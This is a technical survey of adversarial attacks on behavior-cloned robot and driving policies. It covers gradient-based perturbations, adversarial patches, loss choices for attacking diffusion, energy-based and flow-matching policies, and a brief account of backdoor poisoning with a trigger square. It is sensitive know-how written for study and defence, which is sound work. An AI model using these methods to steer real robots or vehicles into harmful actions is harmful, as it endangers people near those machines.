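# Adversarial observation perturbations against behavior-cloned robot and driving policies

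## Policies that copy demonstrations, and inputs built to mislead them

Behavior cloning trains a machine to control a robot or vehicle by copying recorded demonstrations. A person drives a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A neural network then learns to produce the same actions from the same readings. Engineers call the resulting mapping from observations to actions a policy.

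Like most neural networks, these policies are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input computed to mislead them. A small change to a camera image, or a printed patch with the right pattern, can make the policy take actions that no demonstrator would take in the same scene. This matters for the security of robots and self-driving cars, and it bears on the broader claim that a machine trained only to copy people will act only in ways that people do.

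### Learning from demonstrations

Training starts from a dataset of pairs $(o_1, a_1), \dots, (o_N, a_N)$. Each observation $o_i$ holds everything the policy receives at one step, such as camera images, joint positions and speed, and each $a_i$ is the action that the demonstrator took at that step. With $\pi_\theta$ standing for a policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, training searches for the weights that make the average error over the dataset as small as possible:

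$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. In the simplest version, it is the squared distance $\|\pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i\|^2$. This is supervised learning, as in image classification, but with the demonstrator's action in place of the label. The policy learns without rewards or trial and error. The sum includes only recorded observations, so the loss does not directly constrain the policy's output for any other image.

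The usual early example is ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The version described in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) took in a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and an 8 by 32 laser range image, and had 45 output units for steering, running from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained this version on 1,200 computer-generated road images paired with the correct steering, rather than on a person's driving. It then drove a 400-meter path through the campus woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes later training in which the network learned while a person drove, with the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of this training, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles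 per hour.

However, the human driving data contained no examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because competent drivers stay in the middle, and the network would eventually drift toward the edge. Pomerleau used software to make 14 sideways-shifted copies of each image and corrected the steering target for each one. This worked because he knew which observations were missing. An attacker looks for missing observations that nobody has thought of, among images that differ from the recorded ones in ways no ordinary drive would produce.

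### What policies receive and produce

Present-day policies have far larger inputs. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on robot-arm policies that receive 84-by-84-pixel color images from a front camera and a wrist camera, along with readings of the arm's position. The two images alone contain more than 42,000 numbers. The policy outputs seven numbers, which on such arms typically set the movement and rotation of the hand and the opening of the gripper. Driving policies take in one or more camera images, often with the car's speed, and output a steering angle and sometimes throttle and brake.

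Policies differ mainly in how they map observations to actions. A direct regression policy outputs a single action and is trained on the squared error above. It works poorly when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the lowest squared error is the average, which is to go straight ahead. ALVINN had a related problem at forks in the road, where its output could swing back and forth between the two branches.

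The other families can represent several good actions at once. A mixture model outputs a probability distribution made of several bell curves, and training raises the probability of the demonstrated action. An energy-based policy scores each pair of observation and action, with low scores for what demonstrators did. At run time, it samples many candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest score. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step, guided by the observation, to produce a short sequence of actions called an action chunk. Flow-matching policies work similarly, but use a learned velocity to move the random numbers toward an action. Policies with discretized actions turn movements into entries from a fixed list, so choosing an action resembles choosing the next word in a text.

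A vision-language-action (VLA) model joins a pretrained vision-language model to an output stage for actions, and developers then train the whole on robot trajectories, according to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026). The output stage belongs to one of the families above. Early VLA models predicted discretized actions, while more recent ones generate continuous actions by diffusion or flow matching, according to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026). A third design, listed as OFT in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), returns to direct regression. Each family has its own training loss, so the choice of output stage affects which quantity an attacker should target.

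### Searching for the worst allowed input

An attack runs the training problem backwards. The attacker holds the weights $\theta$ fixed, treats the observation as the thing to adjust, and drives the loss up:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L\big(\pi_\theta(o + \delta),\, a\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put the problem in this form for image classifiers, and the same form applies directly to cloned policies. A cloned policy's loss measures distance from the demonstrator's action, so the attacker looks for the allowed image on which the policy's action is furthest from the demonstrator's. The label $a$ stays the same because a person is assumed to act the same way in the slightly altered scene. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead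 picks an action $a'$ and minimizes the policy's distance from it.

The cheapest way to find a good $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The gradient $\nabla_o L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The same backpropagation routine that trains the network computes it in one pass. The method then moves every pixel by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

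$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(\pi_\theta(o), a)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$o^{t+1} = \Pi_{o+S}\Big(o^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{o} L(\pi_\theta(o^{t}), a)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For a per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The method is called descent, although it increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. The loss surface of a neural network has many separate peaks, so attackers often restart from random points. Mądry and colleagues did this up to 100,000 times for a single image. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone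 would do much better. They could not rule out a rare, much higher peak, so a failed attack is evidence of resistance but does not prove it.

The set $S$ is the perturbation budget. The most common budget limits how much each pixel can change, usually as a fraction of the brightness scale, so 4/255 allows a change of up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Kalra and colleagues used 16/256 in their main experiments and went up to 32/256, where the pattern is visible. These limits roughly approximate what a person would notice.

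An adversarial patch follows another rule. The attacker may change only one region but may put anything in it:

$$\tilde{o} = (1-m)\odot o + m \odot p$$

The mask $m$ equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, $p$ is the content of the patch, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget now limits the patch's area. Even an obvious patch can be practical because someone can print it and leave it on a table. A shift spread over the whole image, by contrast, generally requires tampering with the camera or its data.

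Both formulas for computing $\delta$ need the policy's weights, so attacks that use these formulas are white-box. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows only the type of policy and its architecture, trains a substitute, and relies on the perturbation transferring to the real policy. A black-box attacker knows neither the type nor the architecture, and must use a perturbation computed for a different type of policy or query the target and observe its outputs. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, while Kalra and colleagues apply it to anyone who has the trained weights. An attacker could realistically have the weights, because developers often publish them. For three of the five policy types in their study, Kalra and colleagues used checkpoints that the creators of Diffusion Policy had released.

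### Why small changes add up: a linear steering example

In a simple example, a policy computes the angle of a steering wheel as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either 0.001 or -0.001 radians. Half are positive, turning the wheel right as the pixel brightens, and half are negative. The attacker may shift each pixel by 4/255, or about 0.0157, which is hard to see.

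One pixel shifted by that amount turns the wheel by 0.0000157 radians, less than a thousandth of a degree. The attacker, however, brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, so all 10,000 contributions point the same way:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.157 \text{ radians} \approx 9^\circ$$

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each shift. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

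$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{4}{255} \approx 0.00157 \text{ radians} \approx 0.09^\circ$$

The two images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one makes the policy turn the wheel a hundred times as far as the other. When the weights are all the same size, this factor is the square root of the number of pixels, regardless of that size. The factor is smaller when the weights are unequal, because a policy that relies on only a few pixels gives the attacker few effects to add up.

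Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why classifiers are easy to fool, and their one-step method finds the optimal perturbation for a linear model. Their simplest classifier distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate, which the method raised to 99 percent, though with a much larger shift of a quarter of the brightness scale.

Kalra and colleagues found a similar contrast in robot policies. A diffusion policy that had to fit a square nut over a rod succeeded in 96 percent of attempts with random noise within their budget, but in 1 percent with a single fixed pattern computed from the policy's weights. The noise was somewhat weaker than coin-toss shifts because they drew each value evenly from the permitted range. On an easier lifting task, however, random noise cut the success rate of their mixture-model policy from 95 percent to 41 percent.

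Unlike the weights in the example, a deep network's weights do not stay at a fixed size as images grow. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the combined effect of aligned shifts grows with the square root of the number of input values. Four times as many pixels would then double the effect, rather than quadruple it as in the fixed-weight example.

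The second departure, which is more serious for the linear explanation, is that the effective weight of a pixel in a deep network changes as the image changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers built from many linear pieces and computed exactly where one piece ends and the next begins. The straight line from an image to its gradient-sign version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250 percent on average. They concluded that the linear explanation is false as stated. Their networks were small classifiers, but nothing suggests that a large policy would be closer to linear. The arithmetic still explains how thousands of invisible pixel shifts can add up to a large shift in the output, but the 9 degrees would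 be a poor forecast for a real network. The changing gradient is also a good reason to recompute it at every step.

### Neighboring problems

An adversarial perturbation changes the inputs of a deployed policy and leaves the policy itself untouched. NIST classes this as an evasion attack, and interference with the training data or the model as poisoning. The two can look alike because a poisoned policy may also respond to a small patch. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, pasted a red square of 3 by 3 pixels into 5 percent of the frames in which the demonstrator of a simulated racing game was accelerating, about 2.3 percent of all the data, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The cloned policy drove almost as well as a clean one, but it had learned to associate the square with accelerating and did so on 96 percent of the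 frames to which they added it. An adversarial perturbation needs no such preparation and works on a policy trained on unaltered demonstrations, so good demonstrations do not guarantee good behavior.

VLA models also accept instructions in words, so an attacker can give a harmful one. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat harmful instructions, attacks on sensor input, and malicious signs in the room as separate cases. The robot reads such a sign correctly but wrongly treats it as a command, whereas a perturbed image corrupts the sensor data itself. Of the 58 attack records in their survey, 29 involve raw sensor input of some kind.

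Bad weather and poor light also corrupt images, but nobody has optimized the corruption to mislead the policy. In the steering example, brightening every pixel by 4/255 would not move the wheel, because the positive and negative weights cancel. Real fog or low sun can still make a policy fail, because it changes pixels by far more than 4/255 and over large connected areas, where the effects may not cancel. Liu and colleagues classify failures by cause. Missing an obstacle in natural conditions is a safety failure, and missing it because of a patch is also a security failure, even if the collision is identical. The two kinds of failure also need different tests. Driving a thousand times in fog gives an estimate of how often fog causes a crash, but very little information about the worst image someone could construct on a clear day.

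## What counts as an action no demonstrator would take

A perturbed image can make a car swerve or a robot arm freeze or drop a cup. People sometimes drop cups too, so a failed task does not by itself show that a policy has stopped acting like its demonstrators. Showing that requires comparing the policy's actions with the human behavioral range, the set of actions a demonstrator might take in the same scene.

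Let $s$ be the scene as a person would see it, together with the instruction the person is following and the last few moments of motion. Let $P_H(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a demonstrator in that scene takes action $a$, or one within a small margin of it. The margin is necessary because steering angles vary continuously, which gives any exact angle a probability of zero. The range is then

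$$\mathcal{H}(s) = \{\,a : P_H(a \mid s) \ge \tau\,\}$$

where $\tau$ is a small cutoff, such as one in a thousand. A perturbation $\delta$ drives the policy out of the range when

$$\pi_\theta(o+\delta) \notin \mathcal{H}\big(s(o+\delta)\big)$$

Here $s(o+\delta)$ is what a person would see if a screen displayed the perturbed observation. If the person sees the same straight road as before, then $s(o+\delta) = s(o)$, and the attack does not change the range.

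The definition also has to cover sequences of actions. A car moving at 15 meters per second and pointing one degree away from its lane drifts sideways by about 26 centimeters each second. Drivers make and correct such errors all the time, but on a clear road an attentive driver would not let the car drift for seven seconds and move 1.8 meters sideways.

### Strange motions, misplaced motions and ordinary failures

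Some motions would look wrong in any scene. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) reports that researchers have penalized spinning and shaking to make game-playing and robot agents more human-like. Another example would be a robot arm that reverses direction many times a second. An observer who doesn't know the task can still recognize such a motion by checking that nothing like it appears in the demonstrations.

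A hard right turn on a straight road is an action no demonstrator would take, even though the motion itself is ordinary. Drivers make it at junctions every day, and a large driving dataset contains thousands of examples. The turn falls outside the demonstrators' range only because the range is defined by what people do in this particular scene. If it covered everything demonstrators ever do, it would include this turn and nearly everything else the controls allow.

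*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case that involved no attack. The researchers trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position, and then gave it pictures of a cat and a dog. The policy still output a sequence of actions almost identical to one of the demonstrations. They scored the similarity as 1 minus a ratio: the distance between the policy's sequence and the nearest demonstration, divided by the distance between that demonstration and the next nearest. A score of 1 means an exact replay, and the scores stayed close to 1 whatever the images showed. The motions came from human demonstrations, but no demonstrator would reach for a cup on seeing a picture of a cat. The researchers expect this memorization to weaken with much larger datasets.

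A missed grasp is usually neither strange nor out of place, since the gripper sometimes closes a centimeter too early even when a person is guiding it. An attack that causes only such misses does damage while each attempt stays within the range of what demonstrators do. The robot may still miss far more often than a person would. If demonstrators miss one grasp in 20, and misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. This departure in reliability deserves separate mention because a robot that keeps missing a cup poses a different danger from one that swings its arm at a bystander.

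### Measuring the departure

The simplest measure is the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, which many policies are trained to minimize. But this treats one person's choice as the only acceptable one. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that several realistic actions are generally available at any moment. A policy that passes an obstacle on the left when the recorded driver passed on the right has a large error even though it has done nothing unusual. Equal errors can also have very different consequences. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of merging into the left or right lane of a freeway, where the error may be identical but one lane is empty and the other has a car in it.

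Averages also hide brief errors. Two driving models in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Converting a series of actions into the path the car would follow helps somewhat. In *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026), errors in the resulting path correlated more strongly with driving success than errors in steering or acceleration alone.

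Normalized action discrepancy (NAD) puts the distance on a common scale. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* for arms whose actions have seven components. For component $i$, let $a^i$ be the recorded value, $\hat a^i$ the policy's value, and $a^i_{\min}$ and $a^i_{\max}$ the limits of the controls. Averaged over the set $I$ of components under attack,

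$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{|\hat a^i - a^i|}{\max\big(|a^i - a^i_{\min}|,\; |a^i - a^i_{\max}|\big)}$$

If a control runs from -1 to 1 and the demonstrator chose 0.2, the largest possible error is 1.2. A policy that chose -0.1 is off by 0.3, which is 25 percent of that maximum. A score of 100 percent means the error was as large as the controls allow.

Wang and colleagues computed adversarial patches for OpenVLA, a VLA model with discretized actions, and tested them on four groups of simulated tasks. The results below are for patches aimed at the three action components that move the hand through space. Without a patch, the policies failed in 23.5 percent of attempts on average.

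| Aim of the patch | NAD | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the ordinary classification loss | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| Push each component toward its farthest limit | 17.9% | 100% |
| Turn the hand away from its intended direction | 14.5% | 89.7% |

The patch with the smallest discrepancy caused more failures than the one that turned the hand away. Large errors can also be harmless. When Wang and colleagues forced one rotation of the hand to zero, the failure rate was 67.6 percent, compared with 99.5 percent when they did the same to one of the movement components. They suggest that many of the tasks do not need that rotation.

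The main problem with using NAD to judge human-likeness is that its denominator reflects the limits of the machine rather than the variation among people. If a steering wheel turns 450 degrees each way, an error of 45 degrees on a straight highway gives a NAD of only 10 percent, although no sane driver would turn the wheel that far at speed. Passing an obstacle on the other side could give a higher NAD and still be normal driving.

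A drop in success rate is weak evidence of non-human behavior because success rate measures only the outcome, not the actions that led to it. In the zero-forcing attack, holding the arm's motion along one axis at zero made nearly every attempt fail. Demonstrators constantly keep the arm still along one axis for a moment, but none would do so for the whole task. Detecting that difference requires a record of the actions.

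Human raters also distinguish human-likeness from task success. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), 50 people judged videos of simulated humanoids on both, and they rated some behavior as human-like even when they thought the task had failed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the simulated driving model with the highest realism score, 0.755, had a worse collision rate and completed fewer of its tasks.

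That realism score is from the Waymo challenge, which comes closer to the definition because it compares whole distributions of behavior. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes the procedure. A model generates 32 possible futures for each recorded scene, and the evaluator estimates how probable the real drivers' speeds, distances and other features are under the model. Testing an action against the human behavioral range requires the reverse, the probability of the policy's action under human behavior. The two measures differ greatly for rare, extreme errors. Suppose a policy drives like a person nine times out of ten and otherwise swerves. Each recorded human action still has 0.9 times its usual probability under the policy, so the average penalty $-\ln q(a_{\text{human}} \mid s)$ rises by only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$. If one driver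 in a million would swerve there, the reverse penalty $-\ln P_H(a_{\text{policy}} \mid s)$ is about 13.8 for each swerve.

The reverse measure is hard to compute because a driving log records only one person's action at each moment. Researchers would have to pool similar scenes or ask several people to act in the same one. Errors in the log can also distort scores. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road, so models that collided more could score as more realistic.

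### Scenes that mislead people too

If someone paints a convincing picture of open road on a wall, a driver who sees open road will keep going. A policy that keeps going is therefore taking an action a demonstrator would take, even though it ends in a collision. The same is true of a policy that follows realistic false lane lines out of its lane. This is dangerous, but a person would be deceived in the same way.

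This verdict depends on whether the demonstrator sees the scene directly or through the policy's camera. A driver at the windshield might notice that the painted road has no depth, while someone watching the camera feed might not. The definition above uses the feed so that the policy is judged only on information its sensors supplied.

People overlook some false cues rather than being misled by them. In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), participants watched simulated driving videos containing shadows designed to mislead lane-detection software, and missed them 80 percent of the time on a clear day and 85 percent on a wet road. Drivers who see only an ordinary shadow will presumably keep steering by the real lines, so a policy that steers by the shadow instead is outside the range of actions a demonstrator would take.

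A visible patch can also leave the range of actions a demonstrator would take almost unchanged, because people can notice something without acting on it. In *IAP* (2025), 28 participants picked out ordinary adversarial patches 94.5 percent of the time and patches designed to be invisible 4.2 percent of the time. Neither figure shows that anyone mistook the object in the picture. Drivers surveyed for *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) considered the subtler adversarial road patches as innocent as normal ones. More conspicuous patches can change what people do. The physical patches in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) led to a takeover rate of 80 percent among people imagining themselves in a car with driver assistance. The range for a scene with an odd patch should therefore include slowing down or, for a robot arm, pausing, but still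 exclude swerving toward the next lane.

People can even guess what label a patch will make a classifier output without being misled themselves. In most of the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), participants tried to predict a classifier's wrong label. One experiment used images with a small adversarial patch in a corner and had participants choose between the classifier's label and a random alternative. They picked the classifier's label 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, according to a reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020). Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking *like* a thing from looking *to be* that thing, since a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one.

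Even the resemblance is often weak. Dujmović and colleagues took ten abstract patterns that a classifier had labeled with over 99 percent confidence and asked people to choose among four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8 percent of the time. When the other labels named objects that shared the pattern's obvious colors or shapes, they did so only 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

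### How people respond to small perturbations

For perturbations spread thinly over the whole image, the definition depends on whether a person still sees the same scene. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people with perturbations of 32 brightness steps out of 255, or 40 in one part of the experiment. They computed the perturbations against ten image classifiers, adding a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and participants chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture.

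People made more mistakes with the aligned version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for an experiment with the same design and number of participants. But Elsayed and colleagues report that when people had unlimited time, the perturbations generally did not change what they saw.

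Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two perturbed versions of one picture and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. In one experiment, 52 percent of their choices at 2 steps matched the version the attack favored, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network not used in the attack. The human effect was statistically reliable but tiny, and the task was designed so that the picture's real content could not settle the answer. When people classified a single image instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

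That is about the budget Kalra and colleagues used against robot policies. People can sometimes see perturbations of this size. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people told to look for perturbations identified 42 percent of the altered images at 16 steps and 27.4 percent at 8. Changes over time may be easier to spot. The ten students in *Illusory Attacks* (2022) flagged standard observation attacks on two simple control tasks more than 80 percent of the time. But someone who notices faint noise in an image of a road can still see the road. For ordinary networks, the evidence therefore supports treating the scene as unchanged, so a sudden hard turn under such a perturbation counts as outside the range of actions a demonstrator would take. This evidence is indirect because the studies asked people to judge images rather than to steer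 or grasp.

The assumption is less safe when the attacked network was trained on adversarial images, a common defense. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed perturbations from such networks, showed people the resulting images for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose among nine categories. They limited the total change in each image. At a limit of 30, which would shift each color value by about 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that at only 8 steps, successful attacks on one robust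 classifier "not infrequently" also changed what people saw.

A small budget therefore does not guarantee that the scene is unchanged, and an attack on a defended policy needs a check by human viewers, which a robust classifier cannot replace. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85 percent of the time. The design forces part of this result, because every human answer agrees with exactly one classifier in the pair, so the pair's match rates must average 50 percent. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used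 to make the images. They matched people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3 percent of the time.

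## Computing a perturbation for each kind of cloned policy

An attacker needs a differentiable measure of how wrong the cloned policy's action is, so that the gradient shows which way to change each pixel. The training loss is the obvious choice, and it works well for a policy that computes its action in a single pass. It is less reliable for policies that sample, denoise or classify, because raising the loss may have little effect on the robot's motion.

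### Regression and mixture policies

Against a direct regression policy, the attacker maximizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. An attacker working from recorded frames can look up the demonstrator's action, but a live robot meets scenes that nobody has demonstrated. The attacker can then use the policy's own action on the clean image as a stand-in. The distance starts at exactly zero, and so does its gradient:

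$$\nabla_\delta \|\pi_\theta(o+\delta)-\pi_\theta(o)\|^2 = 2J^\top\big(\pi_\theta(o+\delta)-\pi_\theta(o)\big) = 0 \quad \text{at } \delta = 0$$

Here $J$ holds the derivatives of the action with respect to the pixels. Starting from a small random perturbation gets the search moving.

For a mixture policy, the loss is $-\log p(a \mid o)$, the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's action. Raising it usually means moving the bell curves away from that action, but an attack can also raise it by narrowing a curve, which leaves the most likely motion unchanged. For example, if a single curve's center is 0.02 away from the demonstrator's action, shrinking its standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.005 raises the loss by about 5 without moving the center. This possibility offers the policy little protection in practice. When Kalra and colleagues later attacked their mixture policy through this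 loss with a single fixed pattern, its success rate on the lifting task fell from 95 percent to zero.

The February 2025 version of their study also computed a fresh perturbation for every image. It used projected gradient descent with a limit of 16/256, or 0.0625, and 40 steps of 0.005, enough to cross the allowed range more than once. The targeted attacks aimed for the policy's clean action plus 0.15 in each of two horizontal directions. The diffusion policy outputs absolute positions rather than relative movements, so its targets were 0.45 away. The attack recomputed the target at every step of the task.

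### Energy-based policies

An energy-based policy takes the candidate action with the lowest score, or energy, $E_\theta(o,a)$. Training compares the demonstrator's action $a$ with random alternatives $\tilde a_j$:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-E_\theta(o,a)}}{e^{-E_\theta(o,a)} + \sum_j e^{-E_\theta(o,\tilde a_j)}}$$

An untargeted attack maximizes this loss, which raises the energy of the demonstrator's action relative to the alternatives. It doesn't matter which alternative wins.

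Making the policy output a chosen target action is much harder. The policy selects its action by comparing samples, so a tiny change in the image either leaves the selected action unchanged or switches it abruptly, and neither gives a useful gradient. The attacker can lower the energy at the target instead, but the policy may never sample there. The policy in the study by Kalra and colleagues starts with 1,024 candidates drawn uniformly from the action space. In seven dimensions, that is equivalent to a grid with fewer than three points per dimension. The policy then resamples around the low-energy candidates, adding less noise each round. If the attack has created only a narrow dip in energy at the target, the first round will probably miss it and later rounds will sample elsewhere.

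The February 2025 version solves this by sampling actions near the target and including them in the attack objective. The image must then make the policy favor the whole region around the target, so the policy's search is much more likely to end there.

### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy starts from random numbers $a^K$ and repeats a denoising step, often 100 times:

$$a^{k-1} = \alpha\big(a^k - \gamma\, \epsilon_\theta(o, a^k, k)\big) + \sigma z$$

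The network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current action, $z$ is fresh random noise, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are settings that control the step. A simple attack would compare the finished action with the clean one and backpropagate through the whole chain, which takes 100 passes through the network for each update of the image. The finished action also depends on the random noise, so a perturbation that works for one sample of noise may fail for the next.

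In 2024, Chen, Xue and Chen, in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, avoided the chain by attacking the training task itself. They took a known good action $a^*$, added noise $\epsilon_k$, and looked for an image that made the network estimate that noise badly:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{k,\epsilon_k}\, \big\|\epsilon_\theta(a^* + \epsilon_k,\, k,\, o+\delta) - \epsilon_k\big\|^2$$

Each update draws a new random $k$ and new noise, and needs only one pass. For a targeted attack, they replaced $a^*$ with the target action and minimized the error, so that the denoiser fits the target as if it were the correct action. On the lifting task, they compared attacks using this loss with attacks through the denoising chain, using the same number of updates and the same limit of 0.03 (about 8/255). The shortened chain below uses a faster sampler with eight steps.

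| Attack | Time per attack | Success rate, untargeted | Success rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the full chain | about 70 s | 100% | 52% |
| Through the shortened chain | about 6 s | 90% | 24% |
| Noise-prediction loss | under 2 s | 62% | 2% |

Random noise left the success rate at 100 percent. The targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one in every row, even though attacks were scored only on whether the task failed. This is probably because a fixed target pushes every denoising step in the same direction, while an untargeted attack accepts any error, so errors at different steps can partly cancel.

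The advantage held on other tasks. Chen and colleagues tested ten transformer-based diffusion policies on six simulated tasks, recomputing the perturbation for each observation. Their targeted attack left nine policies with success rates of 0 to 2 percent. The tenth policy pushes a T-shaped block and is scored by the share of the goal area that the block covers. Its score fell from 0.75 to 0.10.

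Their patches, which covered about 5 percent of the image, gave less consistent results. The success rate of one policy for moving a can dropped from 98 to 16 percent, but a lifting policy still succeeded every time. On a tool-hanging task, a patch lowered another policy's success rate from 86 to 2 percent. A patch of random noise lowered it to 12 percent, so most of the drop came from having an unfamiliar object in view.

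The attacker can also save computation by attacking only the late denoising steps, when the action has almost taken shape. The early steps run normally, and the attacker backpropagates only through the last few. With 100 steps, skipping the first 80 would remove 80 percent of the gradient computation, which matches the saving reported in the February 2025 version of the study by Kalra and colleagues. The exact cutoff is unclear because the step condition in that version's pseudocode contradicts both the accompanying comment and the reported saving.

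The full chain has since turned out to be less of an obstacle than the 2024 results suggested. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, backpropagated through an entire sampler, using short samplers for diffusion policies, and changed what the attack asked for. Instead of a particular action, they rewarded any movement in a chosen direction:

$$\min_\delta \; -s\; \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat a_{t,d}(o,\delta)\right]$$

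Here $d$ is an axis, $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk. The resulting patches moved the policy the intended way at least 98 percent of the time in block pushing and simulated drone flight, and 66 to 70 percent of the time in simulated indoor navigation.

They also tried the more conventional approach of matching specific actions. They moved the goal in the image, recorded what the policy did, and optimized a patch to produce the same actions with the goal in its original place. This failed on all four of their tasks. The policy often handled the displaced goal badly, so the actions the patch was optimized to reproduce were often poor. They also allowed large perturbations, with a patch covering a quarter of the image and changes of up to 64/255, so their successful attacks do not show that attacks through the chain would work within the limit that Chen and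 colleagues used.

### Flow-matching policies

Flow-matching policies follow their learned velocity $v_\theta$ for $K$ steps and add no new noise along the way:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \frac{1}{K}\, v_\theta(A_k, o), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

Adding up the steps shows that the final action chunk is the starting noise plus the average velocity. If $\Delta v_k$ is the change that a perturbation causes in the velocity at step $k$, and both runs start from the same noise, then

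$$\|\Delta A_K\| = \Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta v_k\Big\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \|\Delta v_k\|$$

The left side is the displacement of the end point, and the right side is the average disturbance along the path. The robot executes only the end point, where disturbances in opposite directions cancel out. Still, the attacker can work on increasing the disturbance at every step of the path, even when the end point has hardly moved.

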